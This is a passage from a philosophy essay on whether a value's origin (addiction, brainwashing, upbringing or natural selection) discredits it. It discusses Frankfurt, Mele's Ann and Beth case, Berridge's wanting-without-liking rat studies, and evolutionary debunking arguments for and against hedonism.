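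Wei Dai pressed the point with the harsher example of Communists who yearned for communism so much that they endured extreme hardship and even torture for it. An ideology had changed what they longed for, so Wentworth couldn't treat their longing as separate from what society had told them. Wentworth accepted this, and said that once an idea triggers the feeling directly, it has become part of the person's actual values. He compared the change to taking heroin. People usually want to avoid having their values overwritten, because they judge the change by their current values. But afterward they have no particular reason to reverse it, from their own point of view.

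This reply makes the history of a value irrelevant to whether someone really has it. That is quite plausible as an account of what people value, since the Communist under torture plainly cared about communism, but much less plausible as an account of what is worth valuing. Wei Dai asked about a sadist who loves torturing animals although everyone has taught him that it is wrong. Wentworth said such a man might still have practical reasons to stop, such as keeping his friends. He also accepted that if nearly all people enjoyed torturing animals, by their own values they should do a lot of it. Most readers will think those people would be making a terrible mistake, and measuring how much people yearn for something doesn't show what the mistake is.

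It also seems to miss some of people's values. One commenter sincerely believes in helping sick friends but feels only mild annoyance at the thought of driving over with their groceries. Another pointed out that a new relationship excites people more than the same relationship ten years later, when it may matter to them far more.

### Wanting to want

The commenter who raised the example of the addict suggested that the answer lies in the difference between what people want and what they want to want. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made this distinction famous in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is for something such as heroin, while a second-order desire is about one's own desires. Frankfurt was especially interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act.

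Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain the idea with two of Frankfurt's addicts. Both want the drug and want not to take it. The unwilling addict wants the desire to abstain to win, while the wanton addict doesn't care which one does. Frankfurt also describes a willing addict, who is glad of his craving. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, this man would do whatever it took to restore the craving if it weakened.

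Frankfurt was explaining free will. As course notes from Pomona College put it, the unwilling addict's will is not free because it isn't the will he wants to have. Frankfurt's distinction also suggests a test for which desires are a person's own values, though he wasn't addressing that question. A desire counts only if the person wants it to move him. An addict's craving fails this test if he hates it, and a gay man's love for men passes if he is happy to feel it.

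Wentworth's gay man is a problem for the test because he is unhappy about being attracted to men. Suppose his church taught him from the age of six that men who love men are disgusting, and he still believes it. He wants his attraction to go away, just as the unwilling addict wants his craving to go away, so the test gives the same result for both. The willing addict's craving passes, so the test can accept a craving for heroin and reject a man's love for his partner.

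Watson (1982) makes the general objection in his introduction to the anthology *Free Will*. Frankfurt's distinction helps with compulsive desires but leaves open where second-order attitudes come from. The citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition them from birth, might have second-order volitions and act on them successfully. Watson adds that second-order desires are just more desires, with no special authority unless the person identifies with them too. It doesn't help to ask whether the gay man wants to want to be rid of his attraction, since his church may have taught him to want that too.

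The LessWrong commenter answers that people can have false beliefs about what they want to want, and that the ashamed man does while the addict does not. That may well be right about many such men. A man might say he wants to stop loving men when he actually wants his mother to stop crying about it. We could find out by asking whether he would still want to change if his family didn't mind. But some men would say yes and mean it, because they have absorbed the disgust so deeply that it no longer depends on anyone else's opinion. These men are not mistaken about wanting to change, so if something is wrong with their wish, it must be something else.

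### Wanting without liking

The addict might differ from the gay man in how much he enjoys getting what he yearns for. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that wanting and liking depend on partly separate processes in the brain. Liking is the pleasure we get from having something. Wanting, in their technical sense, is the pull that a thing or a reminder of it has on us. In their theory of addiction, drugs sensitise the brain systems behind wanting, so an addict may crave a drug more and more while enjoying it no more than before, or even less.

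Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, tried to produce wanting without liking. They used a virus to make neurons in part of a rat's amygdala respond to light, and implanted an optical fibre so that a laser could activate them. Then they put the rat in a chamber with a metal rod that gave a painful shock when touched. The laser came on whenever the rat went within two centimetres of the rod.

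Control rats, whose neurons did not respond to the laser, touched the rod once or twice and then stayed as far away as they could. Many kicked bedding at it, which is how rats defend themselves against a threat. The stimulated rats kept going back. In twenty-minute sessions, they received an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. About two-thirds of them nibbled or chewed the rod, so some of the shocks were to the mouth.

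The researchers then blocked the way with a barrier. All five stimulated rats they tested climbed over it to reach the rod, about five times in a session. In another test, rats could poke their noses into a hole to hear a sound that had accompanied their encounters with the rod. The stimulated rats poked more than three times as often for this sound as for one they knew from their home cage. When the researchers switched off the laser, the attraction quickly faded, and some rats kicked bedding at the rod for the first time.

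The laser doesn't seem to have made the shocks painless or pleasant, because the stimulated rats flinched just as the control rats did. In a different experiment, the same kind of stimulation made rats freeze for longer when they heard a tone that had come before an unavoidable shock, which isn't what a painkiller would do. The researchers accept that the stimulation may have slightly numbed the mouths of a few animals.

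The rats may have put up with the shocks partly because they enjoyed the laser, but that enjoyment can't explain most of their attraction to the rod. When the rats could switch on the laser by touching a harmless metal spout, only seven out of twenty-nine did so with any enthusiasm. The laser also failed to attract them to a nearly identical rod that gave no shocks. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, weakened this evidence a little when they repeated the experiment and found that about 60% of their rats did work to switch on the laser. But the rats that never did so still took about fourteen shocks a session from the rod, compared with about seventeen for those that did, a difference that was not statistically significant.

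Warlow and colleagues add that their rats may have wanted the rod without wanting the pain. The rats sniffed it and sometimes held back a paw, as though trying to avoid the shock, before they got too close. This makes them a fairly good model of an addict who wants a drug but dreads its effects. We learn less from them about values, because nobody knows whether a rat can yearn for an absent rod as Wentworth yearns for a theory of minds.

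The results still give us a reason to distrust yearning as a measure of value, because something like it can develop for almost anything. They also suggest counting a yearning as a value only if the person likes getting what he yearns for. A long-term addict's yearning for heroin would not count if he no longer enjoys the drug. The yearning of a gay man who loves being with his partner would count, even if he feels guilty the next morning.

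However, heroin is intensely pleasant for many people when they start taking it, so a new addict would pass the test, while a gay man whose shame spoiled every moment with his partner would fail it. The test also can't assess values whose objects the person never experiences. The woman will never find out whether the painting has survived, so she will never like it or be disappointed. If we concluded that she doesn't really value it, or shouldn't, we would be assuming the dependence thesis rather than testing it.

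### What the desire does to the rest of a life

Heroin also tends to displace other desires. The addict in the LessWrong example used to long for other things, perhaps his daughter's company or playing the trumpet, but now he wants heroin more. Warlow and colleagues produced a crude version of this in other rats, which could choose between sugar and an injection of cocaine. Control rats chose each about half the time. Rats that got the laser with one reward, whether sugar or cocaine, soon almost ignored the other. On average, they chose the reward paired with the laser 87% of the time.

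A gay man's attraction to men doesn't usually do this. If he falls in love, he can go on playing the trumpet and seeing his daughter, and he may gain a home and a companion. So we might distinguish the two men by asking how each man's desire affects the other things he values.

In a hostile society, though, the gay man could lose his family, his job and his church, all of which he values, if he lives openly with another man. A rich addict with a pure supply and a discreet doctor might keep his job and his marriage for decades. So we have to separate what the desire does from what other people do about it. Suppose that both men move to a country where nobody minds homosexuality or heroin. The gay man can now have his partner and nearly everything else he values. The addict no longer risks prison or contaminated drugs, but the craving still crowds out his trumpet playing.

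This works better than asking what the men endorse or enjoy, but it leaves some hard cases. The gay man may bring his faith with him and still believe that his love is a sin, even where every neighbour approves. His love then conflicts with something else he values deeply, and the test doesn't determine which should give way. Learning that one of his beliefs is false might resolve the conflict, for example if he thought gay men can't be good fathers and then met several who were.

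Many admirable commitments also crowd out others. Someone who spends thirty years diverting a stream to save a painting will have missed many dinners with friends and family. She probably missed them because she thought the painting mattered more, whereas the addict may agree that his daughter matters far more than heroin and still forget her birthday. That seems to be the important difference, but it depends on the person's own judgment of what matters. This brings back the problem of the ashamed man, since other people may have taught him to judge that his love matters less than his purity.

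A desire's effect on the rest of a person's life is still good evidence in ordinary cases, and both hedonists and their critics can use it. A hedonist will expect a desire that destroys a person's other attachments to make him unhappy, while a critic can object to the destruction whether or not it does. Neither has much reason to worry about the woman who only hopes that the painting will last, since her hope takes up little of her life and fits well with her other interests.

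### Ann and Beth

All three tests look at what a person is like now, or at what her desires do to her life. *Autonomous Agents* (1995), by the philosopher Alfred Mele, describes a case in which that may not be enough. Ann is a philosopher who spends twelve hours a day on her research and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful thought she has decided many things matter more than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to install the same values in Beth overnight and remove any that compete with them. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy, and from then on she works as hard as Ann and enjoys it as much.

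Beth passes the tests that might have separated the addict from the gay man. She wants her love of philosophy to motivate her, and she likes the work. Her love of philosophy crowds out other things, but no more than Ann's does. If only Ann's devotion to philosophy is her own, that seems to be because of how each of them came to have it.

Weimer (2009) takes this view in *Beyond History*. He thinks the present minds of people like Ann and Beth need not differ in any relevant way, so anyone who wants to distinguish them has to look at their pasts. Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling* lists several others who hold that autonomy requires both the right present state of mind and a past free of certain kinds of manipulation.

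Some philosophers have looked for a difference between Ann and Beth as they are now. David Shoemaker suggests that people under mind control can't be autonomous because they can't reflect critically on their implanted values. Weimer replies that the brainwashers need not remove this ability. They could make the new values so central that Beth, presumably like Ann, judges everything else by them and rarely thinks of judging the values themselves.

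One difference might be Beth's memory. If she remembers that until Tuesday she would rather have gone sailing than written another article, she will want to know what happened to her. Once she finds out, she may reject her new values, and the disowning test would then rule them out without a separate appeal to history. The brainwashers could prevent this by giving her false memories of a lifelong passion for philosophy. She would then have a false belief about herself, rather like the guru's follower. But like the hypnotist's subject, she could learn the truth and still be glad of the change, because she would judge it by the values the brainwashers gave her. Weimer makes a similar objection to John Christman's more recent theory, which closely resembles the disowning test.

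### Does the history matter?

Frankfurt seems to think it does not. In a later discussion of free action, he holds that people are responsible for what they do if they identify with the desires that move them, no matter what caused them to have those desires or to identify with them. Weimer takes this to mean that Frankfurt would see no relevant difference between Ann and Beth. Wentworth's reply to Wei Dai has the same implication.

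We can agree that the dean did something appalling without agreeing that anything is now wrong with Beth's love of philosophy. He took away a way of life she had chosen carefully, and he did it without asking, which is enough to condemn him. If Beth were ill in hospital ten years later and asked for her books, it would be odd to refuse on the grounds that she didn't really care about them.

On the other hand, suppose the brainwashers could reverse the procedure the next morning. Beth, who now loves philosophy, begs them not to. Many of us would hesitate to let her refusal settle the matter, and her old friends could reasonably say that the woman they knew had already considered this life and rejected it. Frankfurt's view makes it hard to explain why her earlier judgment should count at all. Perhaps it counts less as the years go by and she finds her own reasons for doing the work.

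Mele tries to state what was wrong with the way Beth got her values. On his account, a person is under a kind of compulsion to have a value if, among other things, two conditions hold:

1. She came to have it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her own principles.
2. As a result, she is practically unable to give it up.

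Beth meets both conditions. Ann may be just as unable to give up philosophy, but nobody bypassed her judgment to bring that about.

Mele doesn't think a good history is enough. He imagines Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to make herself addicted to heroin so that she can study addiction from the inside. Later she concludes that the experiment is too dangerous and tries to stop, but can't. She is now the victim of a craving that began with her own decision. So even a theory that takes history seriously has to take into account what the person thinks of the desire now and whether she can get rid of it. Considering these facts also helps with the case of ordinary addicts, many of whom chose their first dose.

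### Brainwashing and upbringing

Parents instil values in their children long before the children can assess them. If that is slow brainwashing, everyone is in Beth's position. Mele's first condition offers a way to distinguish the two, because a baby has hardly any capacity to control its mental life, so there is little to bypass. Upbringing normally creates this capacity, whereas the dean's brainwashers bypassed one Beth already had.

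This is a real difference, but it excuses too much. A sect that trained its infants to feel terror whenever they doubted its leader would bypass no more than other parents do, yet its methods seem at least as bad as the dean's. It doesn't help to add that a decent upbringing must leave the child able to revise what it has learned, because most adults could never shed their horror of eating human flesh, and nobody thinks that this discredits the horror.

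Some changes in adult life cause trouble too. A man who has never cared for babies may find, a week after his daughter's birth, that he would die for her. Nobody gave him reasons, he didn't assess the change beforehand, and he couldn't undo it. On a simple reading of Mele's two conditions, he looks rather like Beth. One difference is that the dean chose Beth's new values to suit himself. That makes the dean worse than nature, but doesn't clearly make Beth's values worse than the father's. If a small stroke had changed her overnight in the same way, her friends would have had nobody to blame but almost as much reason to be disturbed.

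Perhaps they are disturbed because the change destroyed what Beth already cared about. The father's love for his daughter joined his other values and may have made sense of some of them, whereas Beth's new values replaced her old ones. This would also explain why we mind less about shaping the values of children, who have few settled values to destroy, though it doesn't account for the case of the sect. There may be no sharp line between brainwashing and upbringing. A process may be worse if it bypasses a person's judgment, wipes out what she valued before, or leaves her unable to reconsider.

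### If the brainwashers had installed a love of pleasure

None of these faults depends on whether the new value is about experience. Suppose the dean had preferred relaxed colleagues and sent the brainwashers to Ann. She wakes up caring about nothing for its own sake except how pleasant her days are, and she finds her old devotion to philosophy faintly ridiculous. Ann's history discredits her love of pleasure as much as Beth's discredits her love of philosophy, which is not at all if Frankfurt is right that history is irrelevant. The laser likewise gave some of the rats a fixation on sugar, which rats normally enjoy, as easily as it gave others a fixation on a rod that hurt them.

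A hedonist may rightly reply that nobody needs brainwashing to want pleasure, but nobody needs it to be curious either. The disputed value is Ann's new one, that only pleasant experience is worth wanting for its own sake, and hardly anyone starts out with that. People who hold it have usually arrived at it by argument. That is a respectable way to acquire a value, but no more respectable than the years of thought that led Beth to prefer other things to philosophy.

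The hedonist can also say that pleasure is good however Ann came to want it. Anyone who thinks understanding is worth having for its own sake can say the same about Beth, whose articles may be as illuminating as Ann's used to be.

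## Values that natural selection gave us

Suppose a father finds, a week after his daughter's birth, that he would die for her. Nobody brainwashed him, but his judgment played no more part in this change than Beth's did in hers. The most likely explanation is that parents who cared especially for their own children left more descendants than other parents. That would have happened whether or not children really have a special claim on their parents.

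Some philosophers think that an origin in natural selection discredits many of the values people hold most firmly. Some hedonists add that it doesn't discredit the value of pleasure. If they are right, natural selection is the outside process required for the corruption diagnosis, and it has altered almost everyone's values.

### How selection could shape a value

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues that selection influenced our values indirectly. Animals can inherit a tendency to feel that a situation calls for some response. A bird may feel a pull towards feeding its chicks, and a chimpanzee may feel that a threat to her young calls for protecting them. Our ancestors had such tendencies long before they could put reasons into words, and people's considered judgments still largely follow them. But people probably don't inherit complete judgments,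 such as that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers.

Street's evidence is that people in very different cultures and periods agree that they have reason to stay alive, to help their families and to return favours. We would expect selection to favour these judgments, and the opposite ones are rare. If we had evolved as lions did, men might feel called upon to kill other men's children, and the mothers might not hold it against them. Street admits that all this is speculative, though she trusts the outline more than the details. Her account also explains why parental love is common, but not why a particular father loves his daughter.

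The evolutionary explanation for valuing accomplishment is less secure. In the version of Roger Crisp's argument described earlier, hunters who brought back more food gained a larger share and higher standing. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), Kahane reports a different version, taken from Crisp's *Reasons and the Good* (2006), in which early societies that valued accomplishment did better than those that didn't. On that version, the value could have spread partly through teaching.

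Suppose a man has spent four winters restoring a wooden boat. He is proud of it and thinks the work was worth doing apart from any pleasure it gave him. Both versions of the evolutionary account explain why his ancestors worked hard. But selection could have made them work hard simply by making success pleasant, so neither version yet explains why he values the accomplishment apart from the pleasure. The account of parental love has a similar but smaller gap, because a parent who protected her child only for the pleasure of it might give up on a bad night, and the child might die.

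### From an origin to a verdict

Kahane sets out the form that all such arguments share:

1. We hold a belief about value because we have an intuition that it is true, and evolution explains the intuition.
2. Evolution does not track the truth about value.
3. So we are not justified in holding the belief.

He calls the first step the causal premise and the second the epistemic premise. A process tracks the truth if it tends to produce true beliefs because they are true. Eyesight does this fairly well for nearby objects. Tossing a coin never does, so a person who learns that she formed a belief that way should give it up unless she finds other support.

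Every belief has causes, so finding one doesn't by itself discredit the belief. Someone has suggested that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that made him loathe himself. Kahane points out that this wouldn't refute Marx, who gave reasons for his views that we can examine. A cause discredits a belief only if it fully explains the belief, leaving no role for any process that tracks the truth.

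Debunking arguments therefore weaken a belief most when people can give no further reason for it. The father, asked why his daughter has a special claim on him, may answer that it is just obvious. If selection would have made the claim seem obvious whether or not it was true, its seeming obvious is poor evidence for it.

Parfit thought that an evolutionary explanation of an attitude leaves open whether the attitude is justified, and only stops us from citing the fact that everyone has it as a reason to think it justified. Kahane thinks this conclusion is too weak, because if intuition was our only support for believing the attitude justified, explaining the intuition away leaves that belief with no justification.

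But he agrees with Parfit that the argument can't show that the attitude is mistaken. Losing our justification for one belief doesn't justify the opposite belief, so debunking every rival to pleasure would not by itself show that only pleasure is good.

Kahane also calls the causal premise "an extremely ambitious empirical claim". But defenders of the argument don't have to prove a particular evolutionary explanation, as long as some explanation of this kind is much more plausible than the claim that people detected a truth about value. It doesn't help their opponents to say that a value spread by genetic drift, which is random change in how common a gene is, because that would make the value's origin even more a matter of chance.

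### Street's dilemma

Street uses this kind of argument against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of all our evaluative attitudes. These attitudes include our desires, feelings of approval, and judgments about what matters. A realist has to explain how the independent truths about value relate to the selection pressures that shaped our attitudes. Street argues that the realist can neither deny a relation nor give a believable account of one.

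If there is no relation, selection has pushed our values around as wind and tide push an unsteered boat meant to reach Bermuda. The boat might arrive by luck, but it would be extraordinary if most of our values were right by luck. The realist should conclude that most of them are probably wrong.

A realist could reply that people have spent thousands of years reflecting on their values and correcting them. Street accepts that reflection has changed them a great deal. But she says we can test a value only against other values, so if selection distorted the values we started with, we have been checking distorted values against each other.

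If there is a relation, the obvious proposal is that recognising what was really worth doing helped our ancestors survive. Street calls this the tracking account and compares it with a rival scientific explanation, the adaptive link account. On the rival account, valuing things helped our ancestors because it linked their circumstances to useful responses, as a reflex links touching a hot surface to pulling the hand away. For example, feeding a hungry child seemed called for, so parents did it, and the child lived. This explanation works equally well whether or not feeding the child really was called for. Street thinks it is simpler and clearer than the tracking account, and better at explaining why we value some things and not others.

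She concludes that realism is false and that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value things, not that we should give up our values.

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, replies that a realist can accept one side of the dilemma if a certain normative claim is true and the other side if it is false. Either way, he says, the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts realists already had about how we know what is valuable. We might apply this kind of reply to the claim that it is good for children to survive. If the claim is true, selection gave parents a true belief merely by favouring whatever kept children alive, and if it is false, parents who believe it are mistaken.

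The reply shows that a belief can be true even if the process that produced it wasn't aimed at truth. But we would still need a reason to think that children's survival is good, and selection also explains our confidence in that. And if a hedonist can say that selection happened to give us a true belief about pleasure, the father can say the same of his belief about his daughter.

Philosophers still disagree about which principle explains why a belief's origin would make it unjustified. Koon (2021), in *The epistemology of evolutionary debunking*, reports serious challenges to the principles used by Street and by Richard Joyce, a philosopher who developed a similar argument about morality. He offers a new account meant to avoid these challenges, so the problems with Street's and Joyce's versions may not defeat debunking arguments in general.

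### Debunking everything except pleasure

To support the dependence thesis, a hedonist must argue that our beliefs in the value of accomplishment, special love, knowledge and beauty come from processes that don't track the truth, while our belief that pleasure is good has better support. This argument differs from Silverstein's account, in which people learn during their own lives to want the truth because deception tends to hurt them.

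Crisp's argument about accomplishment is selective in this way. He also recommends testing our intuitions by asking whether they come from upbringing, authority or our own likes and dislikes. According to Kahane, Crisp thinks the intuition that it is rational to pursue our own interests passes this test better than any other. But the philosophers Stuart Rachels and Torin Alter point out that animals that care more about themselves tend to leave more offspring. If an evolutionary explanation discredits the boat restorer's pride, it seems to discredit the intuition about self-interest as well.

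A hedonist can give up self-interest and keep pleasure by saying that everyone's pleasure matters equally. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer take a similar route when they try to resolve the conflict that troubled Sidgwick between pursuing our own good and pursuing everyone's. They argue that evolution undermines views that give extra weight to ourselves or people close to us, but not the principle of universal benevolence. Singer had earlier argued that selection can explain why we help relatives and people who help us in return, but not why we should care equally about everyone, since such concern doesn't spread our genes.

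On this view, the father isn't justified in thinking that his daughter has a stronger claim on him than a stranger's child. He can keep looking after her, because children do better when particular people are devoted to them, but that is the kind of reason Railton's hedonist gives for loyalty.

Kahane doubts that widening a discredited concern can justify it. He imagines a man who longs to count the blades of grass in his own backyard. Someone might object that his backyard isn't special, so if he counts any grass, he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting one lawn is pointless, so is counting them all. Similarly, if natural selection discredits our concern for those close to us, extending that concern to everyone doesn't justify it. Singer could answer that reason reveals universal benevolence independently of our love for our families. This would meet the objection if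 it were true, but people who claim rational insight into special obligations could say the same.

Kahane (2014) goes further in *Evolution and impartiality*, arguing that if the evolutionary argument against partiality succeeds, we must also give up our conviction that suffering is bad, and that if we can defend that conviction, the argument against partiality fails. The first claim is hard to resist, since selection explains our hatred of suffering at least as easily as the father's love. The second is less secure, because someone might find a defence that works only for suffering.

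Even if universal benevolence survived, it would not settle whether only pleasure matters, because the duty to promote everyone's good leaves open what is good for people. A benevolent person could hope that strangers restore boats and make discoveries, independently of the pleasure the strangers get from it. The dependence thesis therefore needs a defence that singles out pleasure and pain.

### Sinhababu's argument for hedonism

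Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, offers such a defence. He begins with disagreement, though he thinks evolutionary debunking could do the same work. In outline:

1. In any moral disagreement, at least one side is wrong.
2. People disagree widely about fundamental moral questions, so there is a great deal of moral error.
3. When error about a subject is that common, we should keep only the beliefs about it that come from reliable processes.
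4. The only reliable process that produces moral beliefs is looking inward at what our experiences are like, and it tells us that pleasure is good and displeasure bad.
5. So we should give up all our moral beliefs except that one and whatever follows from it.

Sinhababu's most vivid evidence of disagreement comes from the *Odyssey*. After Odysseus kills his wife's suitors, his son Telemachus slowly hangs twelve servant women because they were insolent and slept with the suitors. In the poem, this is a minor event on the way to a happy ending. Sinhababu thinks an influential culture could accept this only if its basic moral intuitions were very unlike ours.

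The fourth step relies on a comparison with colour. When you look at a lemon, you can attend to your experience of yellow and notice its brightness. He says you can notice the goodness of a pleasant experience in the same way. He occasionally doubts that pleasure is good, but eating or drinking something that tastes good convinces him again. Some people think certain pleasures, such as sexual pleasure, are bad, but he attributes this to guilt and disgust, which he considers less reliable.

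He uses the same comparison to answer Street. Animals that couldn't tell what they were experiencing would have formed poor beliefs about their surroundings and died. Selection therefore favoured accurate introspection, as it favoured accurate eyesight. The belief that pleasure is good is a by-product of that accurate introspection.

Street had considered abilities that are by-products of selection. She accepts that people can do astrophysics although selection never favoured astrophysicists, because the ability grew out of more basic abilities to understand the physical world. But she argues that a basic ability could produce true beliefs about value only by fluke unless it already detected value in some way.

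Sinhababu has a good answer if goodness is a feature of pleasant experience the way brightness is a feature of seeing yellow. An animal that could notice such features would then notice goodness, even if selection had not specifically favored noticing it. But an animal needs to know only that it is having a pleasant experience, not that the experience is good in a sense that gives everyone a reason to promote it. The fact that selection made introspection accurate supports the hedonist only if noticing that an experience feels good is already noticing that it has this kind of value.

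The argument also supports a weaker claim than hedonists usually make. Sinhababu says that we should doubt other moral facts, not reject them. If he is right, the woman who hopes the cave painting will last is not justified in believing that it is worth preserving, nor is a hedonist justified in believing that it is worthless. Someone who accepts this argument should therefore suspend judgment about the dependence thesis.

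The selective step is easier to see in Sinhababu's later essay, *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, which states as separate premises that introspection reliably produces the belief that pleasure is good, and that no other process is independently reliable in producing moral beliefs. Introspection can support the first premise, but it can't show whether the father's sense of a special obligation is reliable, so the second has to rest on the arguments from disagreement and evolution. The father might reply that parents in very different societies agree that they have special obligations to their children. Sinhababu would explain this agreement by evolution or upbringing, and he says we have no special reason to attribute it to a reliable process when the rest of morality contains so much error. But people also broadly agree that pleasure is good, and evolution could explain that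 too, so the case for treating the two beliefs differently still depends on introspection.

### Knowing that pain is bad by feeling it

In *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, Carlsmith attacks a general form of this idea. On this view, we have direct access to the goodness of pleasure but not to any other value. That access escapes the doubts that threaten our other beliefs about value, so we are justified in believing only in the value of pleasure. Carlsmith names Sharon Hewitt Rawlette as a prominent advocate of something like this view.

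Part of the appeal comes from comparing pleasure with a colour experience. You might be wrong that a tomato is red, but it is hard to see how you could be wrong about how red looks to you. Advocates say that we are aware of pleasure's goodness just as directly. You might wonder whether an accomplishment that seems good really is good, but they think a pleasure that seems good must be good.

Carlsmith grants for the sake of argument that we know our experiences directly. He replies that this gives us direct knowledge only of pleasure, which is one more thing in the world. Some realists hold that goodness is a further property that no description of the world captures. On that view, knowing pleasure directly doesn't give us direct knowledge of its goodness. Most such realists also hold that this property has no effect on anything, so if it belonged to eating bricks instead of to pleasure, our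 beliefs about value would be the same.

Other realists, including Sinhababu, hold that goodness just is some natural property, as water is H₂O. Carlsmith thinks direct acquaintance doesn't help them either. You can know exactly what pleasure feels like without knowing that "good" refers to it. To learn that, you have to work out what the concept of goodness refers to, and then discover which natural property fits.

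This objection is strong against the claim that introspection alone settles everything. Sinhababu tries to complete the argument with a theory of moral concepts. On his account, hope and delight represent states of affairs as good, and do so accurately when they share the pleasant character of what they are about. But whether pleasure is the only good thing then depends on that theory as well as on how pleasure feels. Someone delighted that an ancient painting has survived does not seem to be representing anybody's pleasure.

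In *Metaethical Experientialism*, Lee defends the more modest idea that facts about what experiences feel like can explain which experiences are good or bad. He invites the reader to heat a skillet for three minutes, press a hand against it for several seconds, and ask whether anyone who knew what that was like could fail to be in a position to know that it was bad. He doesn't expect this to convince a determined sceptic, but he thinks it is a reasonable starting point unless someone has a compelling argument against it.

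He uses "bad" to mean bad for its own sake and to some degree, so he can allow that a painful operation is worth having. He also says he isn't defining badness as pain. If you know how the burn feels, you can know that the experience is bad, but "bad" and "painful" can still mean different things.

If Lee is right, we can know that pain is bad without relying on an intuition that selection would have given us anyway. But he says that things other than experiences may also be good, so someone could accept his view and still believe that friendship and knowledge are good in themselves.

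His view implies hedonism only if we add that our beliefs in other goods are unjustified because we don't learn of them through feeling. That claim would need its own argument, since people seem to know many things without learning them through feeling, such as that 17 is prime.

### Selection and the conviction that pleasure is good

Selection shaped our pleasures as well as our other values. It presumably made sugar taste good to us because sweet fruit kept our ancestors alive. Hedonists can easily accept this because they value the pleasure rather than the sugar, and would recommend something else if selection had made us enjoy that instead.

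Hedonists will find it harder to protect our conviction that pleasure is good and pain is bad. Kahane lists beliefs of this kind among the most obvious candidates for evolutionary debunking. Natural selection would have favoured them whether or not they were true, just as it would have favoured the desire for pleasure. Whatever discredits the father's belief therefore seems to discredit them too.

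Street adds an argument about what pain is. We might define it as a sensation that a creature unreflectively takes as a reason to make the sensation stop. The badness of pain then depends at least partly on the creature's attitude. Or we might define it as a type of sensation that a creature could in principle enjoy. She imagines a man with a broken leg who takes a miracle drug and starts to enjoy the very sensation that used to bother him. It is hard to believe that this sensation still gives him a reason to stop it. With this definition, we also need to explain why nearly everyone dislikes such sensations. The explanation is that creatures who enjoyed the feeling of breaking bones left few descendants, and this holds whether or not the sensation is bad. She says a similar argument applies to pleasure.

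Lee avoids the case of the broken leg by using "pain" only for experiences that hurt. A realist can then say that pain is bad because the sufferer minds it, whatever the sufferer or anyone else believes about its value. That seems a legitimate kind of realism, though Street would not count it as one.

However, this answer makes it harder to dismiss other values. If a sensation can be bad because a creature minds it, we need to know why a painting can't be worth preserving because a woman cares about it. The hedonist will say that minding a pain is part of how it feels, while the painting is outside the woman's experience. That difference is real, but defenders and critics of the dependence thesis disagree about whether it matters.

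Sinhababu instead treats pleasure as a felt quality in its own right, a view he says Street doesn't consider. This answers her dilemma more directly, because the value of pleasure then doesn't depend on the creature's attitude. But we must still accept that the felt quality is valuable, and selection can explain why we are inclined to believe that.

Kahane thinks that realists who use evolutionary arguments against their opponents should expect those arguments to undermine many of their own values too. Such arguments may undermine none of our values or all of them, but if they undermine only some, these are likely to include many of the most basic. He speculates that we might have to replace our present attitudes to pleasure, pain, health and death with an elevated form of perfectionism, the view that what matters is human excellence. He says the resulting ethics would be closer to Nietzsche's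 than to Singer's.

The woman's concern for the painting might survive such a purge comparatively well. Selection can explain why people enjoy beautiful surroundings, but it is less obvious how hoping that a sealed painting lasts would have helped anyone reproduce. Even if her hope is a by-product of a taste for beauty that did help, as a hedonist could say, that wouldn't be enough to discredit it, because Sinhababu himself defends the belief that pleasure is good as a by-product of introspection. The hedonist would have to show that the taste for beauty, unlike introspection, is unreliable about value, and we can't infer this from the taste's origin unless we already know what is valuable.

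### If there is no independent truth to miss

The objection in a debunking argument is that natural selection did not track the truth about value. Kahane points out that this objection makes sense only if there is a truth about value independent of our attitudes. If value depends on our attitudes, the father made no mistake in coming to love his daughter through a process that was good only at spreading genes.

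As with Gloor's anti-realism, we can still criticise some values. Street describes one view on which a person has a reason to do something if she would still think so after making her judgments agree as well as possible with one another and with the facts. On this view, the boat restorer could discover that he has been wrong, perhaps by realising that he missed four winters of his daughter's childhood and that, by his own standards, the boat wasn't worth it. His love for her would then count against his pride, even though selection helped to produce both.

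Street thinks that nothing was valuable before life began, and that things became valuable because living creatures started to value them. A hedonist who agrees with her would have to show that other people's values fail by standards those people accept. Wentworth's critics would probably object that this requirement makes the sadist's values too hard to criticize, since they might be entirely consistent with one another.

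Lee suggests that different kinds of value may need different theories. Realism might be right about the badness of pain, while a theory based on our attitudes might be more plausible for other ethical claims. The burn would then be bad whatever anyone thought of it, and the worth of the restored boat might depend on what people care about. This difference between pain and accomplishment would give hedonists part of what they want. But it would also protect accomplishment from the evolutionary argument, since there would be no independent truth about its value that evolution could have led us to miss.

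### Ideas that are good at spreading

Ideas can spread for reasons unrelated to their truth. A chain letter reaches more people if it threatens bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain, even though the threat is empty. Similarly, a sect that tells its members to recruit their neighbours will usually outgrow one that tells them to live alone. One might therefore suspect that people prize honour or accomplishment only because those values spread easily.

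This argument has the same form as the evolutionary one, and people can use it against one another just as easily. Kahane reports Singer's suggestion that we may think as we do about abortion and suicide because Christianity dominated our society for two thousand years. Nietzsche would have regarded Singer's own utilitarianism as a remnant of the same religion. The philosopher Tim Mulgan raises a similar doubt about the experience machine. Many undergraduates don't find the thought experiment a convincing objection to hedonism, but few of them become professional philosophers, so philosophers' agreement that it is convincing may partly reflect who stayed in the field. That weakens the appeal to their agreement, but it doesn't show that the students who left were right.

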